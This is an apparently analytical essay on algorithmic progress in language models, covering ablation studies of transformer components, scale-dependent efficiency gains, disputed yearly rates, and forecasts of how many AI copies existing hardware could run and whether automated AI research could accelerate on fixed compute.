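*Algorithmic progress in language models* used records of past models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which changes caused the drop. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

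| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each stage instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary embeddings, a way of marking each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the size of training steps | less than 1.05 |

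Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts a total gain of a factor of 21.7. The group measured a gain of only 7.9 when it compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM. For the four changes between an early transformer and a modern one, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33.

The researchers offer the analogy of a Model T engine, which would probably work worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. For the same reason, removing one component from a finished system can exaggerate what that component originally contributed. A study that tests improvements one at a time in this way and multiplies the results will tend to overstate progress.

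They could not test everything, so they looked for published estimates of the rest. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might account for a factor of 2, better training text for 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens for 1.6. Including these brings the total to only about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that pay off at scale

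The group then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4. Putting the older components back into the transformer hardly changed its slope (0.089 instead of 0.093), so the transformer's growing advantage comes mainly from the design itself.

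The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind group found that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model, a rule named Chinchilla after a model the group trained. With 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, or about 64 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual advice of 20. The newer rule therefore also cuts the memory needed for the weights to about an eighth.

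Gundlach's group derived a formula for the gain from this change. It gives the following values.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from the newer rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The gain disappears at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two rules happen to agree, and returns at larger budgets. A researcher who measured it only at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would have concluded that it shrinks as compute increases.

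Extending all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the group got this breakdown.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The newest model's budget is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model. Because the gains multiply, the group compares their logarithms. The first two changes make up 88% of the total on that scale.

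A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is a factor of about 2.1 a year. A 22,000-fold gain over the same period is a factor of 2.5 a year, and Gundlach and colleagues quote 2.8 from the earlier study's doubling time. The remaining gap between the two totals is a factor of 6.5. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold, or a factor of 1.3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues note that this total is less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years. People with small budgets may therefore have gained more from new chips than from new training methods, contrary to the usual view.

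### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is some 65,000 times larger, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slopes into a very large error in the gain. When the group changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, but it isn't evidence for that figure over others in the range. Two changes supplied most of the gain in every variation the group tried.

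Revisions to the paper have also changed the total. An earlier version gave a total above 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3,360 at a smaller budget. Judging by the latest curves, the larger budget explains only about a factor of two of that difference, so most of the rest must come from the revision.

The comparison also depends on a single one-layer LSTM design. The group tried two layers, which performed worse at every size, but it found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. A better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap. Every model in the experiments also trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Longer passages might favour the transformer, since an LSTM must fit everything it has read into its summary.

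The total of 3,360 leaves out better text and better tokens because the group considered the published estimates too uncertain. Anson Ho writes in an Epoch AI newsletter that he thinks better data explains a large part of recent progress. He points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods alone would not explain. He also warns that the way a gain depends on scale could change at larger scales.

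Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the importance of scale. They treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. Replacing the 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to almost 12,000, which is within a factor of two of the original estimate.

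*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence for scale dependence as conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments on models this small. Its appendix gives an extreme version of the idea, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and method quality. With compute at 100, raising method quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect unless compute also increases.

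### Gains that shrink as models grow

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known methods into two groups. *Compute-dependent* methods help little or even do harm until the budget is large, while *compute-independent* methods help about equally at any budget. They tested several of these methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the starting model.

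| Method | Their classification | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The scale-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as predicted. But the combined gain from the methods thought to be independent of scale fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that is a real trend, these methods depend on scale too, but they help small machines more.

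Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The group also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, though a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000, so the results describe only early training. The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention on the larger model is puzzling, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the starting version (3.418 against 3.542), which by the group's definition means a gain of at least 1.

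The classification also depends on which resource is scarce. Multi-query attention makes the cache of earlier tokens much smaller by letting parts of the network share it. In the original 2019 tests, it saved no training compute but cut the time to produce a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Sanderson and colleagues call it compute-dependent because large models run short of memory. An old computer running a small model may also run short of memory, so it could benefit too.

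Their best-known example comes from DeepSeek. One of the researchers also describes it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an article for Epoch AI's newsletter. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million processor-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. Meta used about 11 times as many, 30.84 million hours on H100s, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or slightly worse.

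This difference can't all be credited to one method. The two companies used different processors and different text, and DeepSeek combined mixture of experts with a smaller cache and lower-precision arithmetic. Some people also doubt its reported hours. Even if the ratio is right, it measures the gain at one very large budget, not what the same methods would save on a small one. V3 has 671 billion parameters and the Llama model has 405 billion, so at equal precision V3 needs about two thirds more memory, even though it took less compute to train.

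Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods have supplied perhaps 99% of the total software gain. Davidson objects that researchers can often tell from small experiments what will work in large ones, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. If so, compute-dependent methods may be easy to discover with moderate resources but still do little for anyone with a tiny compute budget.

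### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ

Other researchers have estimated that software improves much faster than Gundlach's group found. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared over many years even though any one test soon becomes too easy. This was possible because many models had taken several of the same tests. The paper then uses the scale to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the more direct approach of looking at how much less compute later models needed to catch up with earlier ones.

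| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher's overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho's best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He argues that progress is fast partly because several methods indicate it. He also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

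Ho also sees a problem with his own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at ten times a year the methods behind V3 should be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to account for a gain that large. He thinks better data and gains that depend on scale may together explain much of the difference, but he isn't sure the numbers add up.

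Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, each twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same period. The gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the yearly improvement is zero, but measured against LSTMs the same series improves by 63% a year. Both results are correct, but only the comparison with transformers predicts what a developer who already uses them would gain by switching.

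The measured gain also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used AlexNet's accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) repeats the calculation with other targets. At 60% accuracy the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, but at 88% it halved every 0.67 months, which would be an improvement of about 250,000 times a year. Catch-up comparisons of language models can produce equally absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

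*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that selection can distort the statistical estimates, because companies choose how much text to train on partly according to how good their methods are. A company with unusually good methods may decide that it can lead the field with less text, while a rival with worse methods uses more to compensate. Extra text then appears to help less than it really does, and the statistical model overestimates how much of the improvement came with time. If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, the model underestimates it instead.

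Whitfill found one sign that the first effect is stronger. In controlled experiments, the exponent for the benefit of more text is about 0.37, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated it at about 0.04 from its records. If selection caused the whole difference, that study would have overstated the rate about ninefold, and a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to about 1.13-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The study attributes the difference to the size of the models in its records.

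Similar estimates may not support one another, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one widely quoted figure of about 3 times a year is for the cost of running models and largely reflects distillation. It happens to be close to two estimates for training.

### Changing the data and the model separately

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Patel and Han in September 2026, describes an experiment that avoids the selection problem. Patel and Han took one public recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of text, from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

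At the largest budget, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The product of these gains is 44, but Patel and Han report that changing both together brought an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. As in Gundlach's experiments, the combined gain is well below the product. They still describe the effects as mostly independent because adding them predicts the test scores quite well, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that savings in compute will multiply.

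The rate of 1.57 is close to the speedrun's 1.6, but this may be a coincidence because the speedrun held the training text constant. Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure is well below 3. Their models may be too small to benefit from some methods, their tests ignore savings in running the models, and other recipes or training texts from the same years might have done better.

Careful selection of text may matter most for small models, which have little room for useless material. A large model can absorb almost everything, and filtering too strictly may force it to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study with a similar result, in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but did harm at large ones. If this holds generally, better text is a software gain that small machines can fully use.

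Rankings in the experiment also changed with the budget. The GPT-NeoX recipe, which is newer than GPT-2's, did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but worse at the largest. Patel and Han think noise in the tests may be responsible. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the text collection from 2019, but they expect it to do better at larger budgets because it is much bigger.

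### Measuring the curve

To check a claimed software gain, a researcher should name a reference model and use it throughout. Somebody deciding whether to switch methods should choose the best alternative available now, while a historian might prefer the best from an earlier year. The researcher should then compare both methods at three or more compute budgets, preferably at least ten times apart. For a fair comparison, each method needs good settings and a suitable model size at every budget, because settings that work well at one budget can work very badly at another.

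For each result the old method achieves, the researcher works out how much compute the new method needs to match it. This usually requires some extra runs of the new method at smaller budgets. Dividing the old method's compute by the new method's gives *f*, and plotting *f* against the budget on logarithmic scales shows whether the gain changes with the budget. A single number describes the gain if the points lie on a level line, but if the line slopes, the researcher should publish the whole curve and the range of budgets it covers.

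The range of compute budgets tested should include that of the hardware in question. For example, tests at three budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP would show the benefit of the Chinchilla rule shrinking steadily, with no sign that it grows at larger budgets. When a claim involves several improvements, the researcher should also test them all together, because multiplying the separate gains gave almost three times the actual combined gain in both Gundlach's and Patel's experiments.

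The largest run is best left out of the fit and used to test it, like the later records in Parameter Golf. With gains of 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 14 at 10¹⁷, the fitted curves predict a gain of about 26 at 10¹⁸. If a real run at 10¹⁸ gave only 15, the curves would be too unreliable to estimate the gain at 10²².

Such a check doesn't have to be expensive. At the speedrun's pace, eight H100s can perform 10²⁰ operations in about seven and a half hours. That is 500 times the compute used in the largest transformer run in Gundlach's study, although an LSTM would take longer because it must process tokens one after another. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published such a test of the LSTM comparison.

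## Using measured limits in forecasts of AI progress

A forecaster who knows how much memory and computing power an AI needs can work out how many copies of it existing machines could run. Forecasting how fast the AI could improve on those machines is harder, because nobody knows how heavily AI research depends on having more compute every year.

### Counting the machines that could run an AI

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke warned that an AI that needs more memory or a new kind of chip can't spread to older machines. The calculation therefore has to leave those machines out:

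copies = machines with enough memory × speed of each ÷ compute one copy needs per second

As an invented example, suppose one copy of an AI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to think at human speed, and the world has three kinds of machine.

| Machine | Number | Memory | FLOP per second | Copies, if the AI fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | 100 million | 16 GB | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 million |
| Older server | 3 million | 80 GB | 10¹⁵ | 3 million |
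| Newer server | 500,000 | 200 GB | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 million |

If the AI fits in 16 GB, the machines can do the work of 10 million copies. If it needs 20 GB, the home computers can't run it and the total falls to 5 million. At 100 GB, the total falls to 2 million. Shrinking the AI from 20 GB to 16 GB therefore doubles the total, but shrinking it further to 10 GB doesn't increase it.

The total measures how much work gets done, not how many copies run at full speed. The AI on each home computer in the example would think at a twentieth of human speed, which might be fast enough for a research problem but not for a conversation. Data centres can get around the memory limit by splitting an AI across several chips with fast links between them, which home computers connected over the internet mostly can't do.

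Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold by five major vendors have the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The January 2026 estimate leaves out home computers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) adds that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power. At the end of 2025, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

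Hippke's other case, an AI that needs a new kind of chip, looks less restrictive when chip sales grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the stock at year's end came from chips less than a year old. An AI that needed a newly released chip could run on very few machines at first, but it might run on many more within a year or two if the chip sold well.

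### How much hardware human-level AI might need

Carlsmith's main method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) multiplies the number of signals crossing the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, by the arithmetic needed to imitate each one. With 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

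In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes starts from the same figures but calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound. He argues that programmers can reproduce what the brain's circuits achieve without simulating every neuron, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating a pocket calculator's transistors. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once developers had spent a few years refining the software.

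At the time, the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷, although this was for a less demanding kind of human-level AI. The next table divides the computing power of 15 million H100s, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, by these estimates.

| Estimate | FLOP per second for one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 150 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 15 million |
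| Metaculus median, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 50,000 |
| Carlsmith, over 90% likely to be enough | 10²¹ | 15 |

The largest figure is ten million times the smallest, so a more exact count of the world's chips would hardly improve the forecast. The table also assumes that every copy fits in memory, and Carlsmith warns that his estimates leave out memory and bandwidth, which are separate constraints.

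Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 GB. In June 2024 he raised this to about 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. That is more than the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090, but he kept his 75% estimate because he had already allowed for errors of this size. He also thinks people use only a small part of their knowledge at any moment, in which case a PC might be able to keep the rest on a disk.

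Measured limits on how much networks can store make the fit tighter. At Allen-Zhu and Li's limit of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 100 billion bits would take 50 billion parameters, or 25 GB if stored at 4 bits each. That is slightly more than the card can hold, even on Byrnes's original guess. A trillion bits would take 250 GB.

Jacob Cannell replied to Byrnes that the amount of stored information is the wrong measure, because circuits that calculate efficiently are seldom compact, and compressing the brain's knowledge would therefore require much more calculation. He estimated that running a network with as many connections as the brain would require moving 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which would take about 100 RTX 4090s. Another commenter worked out that 17 H100s could do the brain's calculations, but that storing one byte for each connection would take 68 TB, the memory of 850 H100s. On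 those figures, the memory requirement reduces the number of copies that a given set of H100s could run by a factor of 50.

The dispute is mainly about whether an AI needs as many connections as the brain or only as much knowledge, and nobody can settle it by studying hardware alone.

At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level AI for a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. Byrnes mentions the objection that a 286 is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of live video. That doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's claim, because VaMoRs drove down a motorway while ignoring most of the pixels. Byrnes's own objection seems stronger. He suspects that the 16 MB of RAM a 286 can use is too little for the knowledge a person draws on, though this is also a guess.

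### Whether AI could improve quickly without more hardware

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems took over all of AI research while the hardware stayed the same. Better software would then increase research effort, so progress would speed up if *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of research effort, were above one.

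In one invented example, an AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern never broke, efficiency would double infinitely many times within eight months, so in reality something would have to stop it.

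Software progress could be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from past research.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
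| SAT solvers | 3.5 |

Researchers in all these fields were also getting faster computers, which may have produced some of the gains. After also allowing for improvements in ability, Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI research is 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, so progress might or might not speed up.

They discuss two main obstacles. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and each new generation of AI may need months of training.

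More efficient methods would let the same chips run more experiments of a given size. AI researchers could also design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and use small tests to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. However, small tests can be misleading when a gain depends on scale, as with the Chinchilla rule.

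Developers could shorten training by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain makes training three times as fast and leaves a tenfold gain for building a more capable system. The NanoGPT speedrun shows that training time can be cut greatly for a small model, although its results suggest that steps that must run one after another are harder to cut. Developers could also rely on improvements that need little or no retraining, such as better prompts and tools.

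### Forethought's forecast

In August 2025 Forethought published a model that uses these ideas to estimate probabilities. It starts when AI can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, and it holds compute constant from then on.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
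| Distance to the effective limits on software, in orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 | 11 |

Forethought started with the *r* of 1.4 measured in image recognition. It raised this value to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after training, then lowered it to account for fixed hardware. One of the reductions multiplies *r* by 9/16 to allow for methods that work only at ever larger budgets. This factor comes from two estimates of how fast image recognition became more efficient. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in one estimate and every 16 months in the other, which held accuracy fixed.

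Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes 11 days. With every input at its median, the doublings get slightly faster for a while, then slow down as *r* falls below one. The first 24 doublings take about ten months. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so they amount to three years of overall progress at the recent rate.

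Over the whole range of inputs, Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that three years of progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that ten years would. Letting training runs shorten as progress speeds up changes these figures by one or two percentage points. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

The distance to effective limits is especially uncertain. Forethought supposes that the first such AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, compared with perhaps 10²⁴ for everything a person's brain does in 30 years. This leaves room for about four orders of magnitude of improvement, with an uncertainty range of two to six, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Better learning material, better algorithms and other advantages over the brain might add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

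Most of those further factors are guesses, such as a factor of 3 to 300 for the quality of the material. Multiplying them gave up to 14 orders of magnitude, which Forethought cut to 10 because some gains might overlap. That caution seems right, since even measured gains had a smaller combined effect than their product in Gundlach's and Patel's experiments.

The 6 to 16 orders of magnitude describe how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute. They don't mean that an AI of the same ability could be trained on a machine a million times smaller. Forethought thinks the limit on shrinking the hardware could be much closer, and says a basic calculator could never match a top human expert, a point similar to hippke's about the Atari and the car.

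### The compute bottleneck

Forethought's model has no fixed maximum for the speed of research. A common formula from economics adds one:

speed = (0.5 × compute^*ρ* + 0.5 × labour^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Compute, labour and speed all start at 1, and compute and labour have equal weight as inputs. The exponent *ρ* sets how well one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is below zero, labour^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute still at 1, the speed can never exceed 0.5^(1/*ρ*). This limit is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32, for *ρ* = −0.2 and about 5.7 for *ρ* = −0.4.

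| Labour multiplied by | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.1 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| No limit | No maximum | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

These speeds also ignore the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would slow progress further once the speed neared its maximum.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the dispute over which value of *ρ* to use. Epoch AI had argued that inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy, and cited a study of US manufacturing that implies a *ρ* of about −0.4. If AI research had a similar *ρ*, even unlimited labour couldn't produce the eightfold initial speed-up that is the median in Forethought's later forecast.

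Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, doubts that figures from factories apply to automated research. The studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection because the effect of *ρ* over such a small range would be very hard to detect in real data. When labour doubles, the formula predicts a 41% rise in speed if *ρ* is zero and a 38% rise if it is −0.4.

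The factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one. Estimates of *ρ* also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the resources they have. AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

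Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. A critic could object that researchers learn much only from experiments close to the size of the largest models. Davidson responds that the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This weakens the objection, but total compute was still growing, so researchers could run more and larger tests below that size. The past ten years therefore don't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

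His last main argument is that the usual values of *ρ* imply implausibly low maximum speeds. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he favours a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low maximum. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 in under a year.

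### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that software progress depends on compute for experiments and not on labour, which is nearly the opposite of Forethought's assumption. They forecast the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

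Under their assumptions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to twofold, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) would then take 8.6 years instead of 4.3.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown would delay 50% reliability on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and 80% reliability by seven years. The second delay is longer because AI reaches 80% reliability later, so more of the progress happens during the slowdown. In a variant where the number of researchers also matters and keeps growing, halving compute growth cuts growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by about 45% instead of 50%.

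Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models with more training compute had longer horizons. The relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, but it flattened at the top. This supports the idea that compute helps when the software stays the same. It doesn't test whether software progress itself needs growing compute, the assumption that rules out rapid progress on fixed hardware.

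Figures from 2026 fit strict proportionality between compute growth and time-horizon growth less well. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, about 2.4 times as fast as the older trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, or doubled every six months, which is only slightly faster than before. Something besides compute growth may have lengthened the horizon, though this compares one company's chips with models from several developers.

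Patel and Han's 2026 experiment also found an improvement of about 1.57 times a year at fixed training budgets. But the people who developed the training recipes and texts it used had more compute to work with each year, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have found without that increase.

A developer that is growing faster than the whole industry seems bound to slow down eventually. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If its computing power kept quadrupling every year while the world's stock, as estimated by Epoch AI, kept tripling, OpenAI would own every AI chip in less than eight years.

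### Common errors

A measurement from one field can be badly wrong for another. Someone who took *r* from chess would expect progress from automated AI research to slow down, while someone who took it from SAT solvers would expect it to keep accelerating. The roughly 50-fold saving in chess is also a poor guide to how many more copies of a language model a data centre could run.

Forecasters also make mistakes when they assume that a gain at the largest compute budgets applies at every budget. For example, the transformer's estimated compute saving over the LSTM is much smaller at small budgets. A forecast for home computers should use the smaller figure, and a forecast for fixed hardware should exclude gains that appear only when budgets grow. Forecasters should also check whether the saving applies to training or to running the AI, since only a saving in running it changes how many copies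 existing machines can run.

Slow progress is poor evidence of a cap, as the speedrun showed. In Forethought's model with median inputs, progress starts to slow after about eight doublings, when more than 80% of the 44 doublings needed to reach software's effective limits remain.
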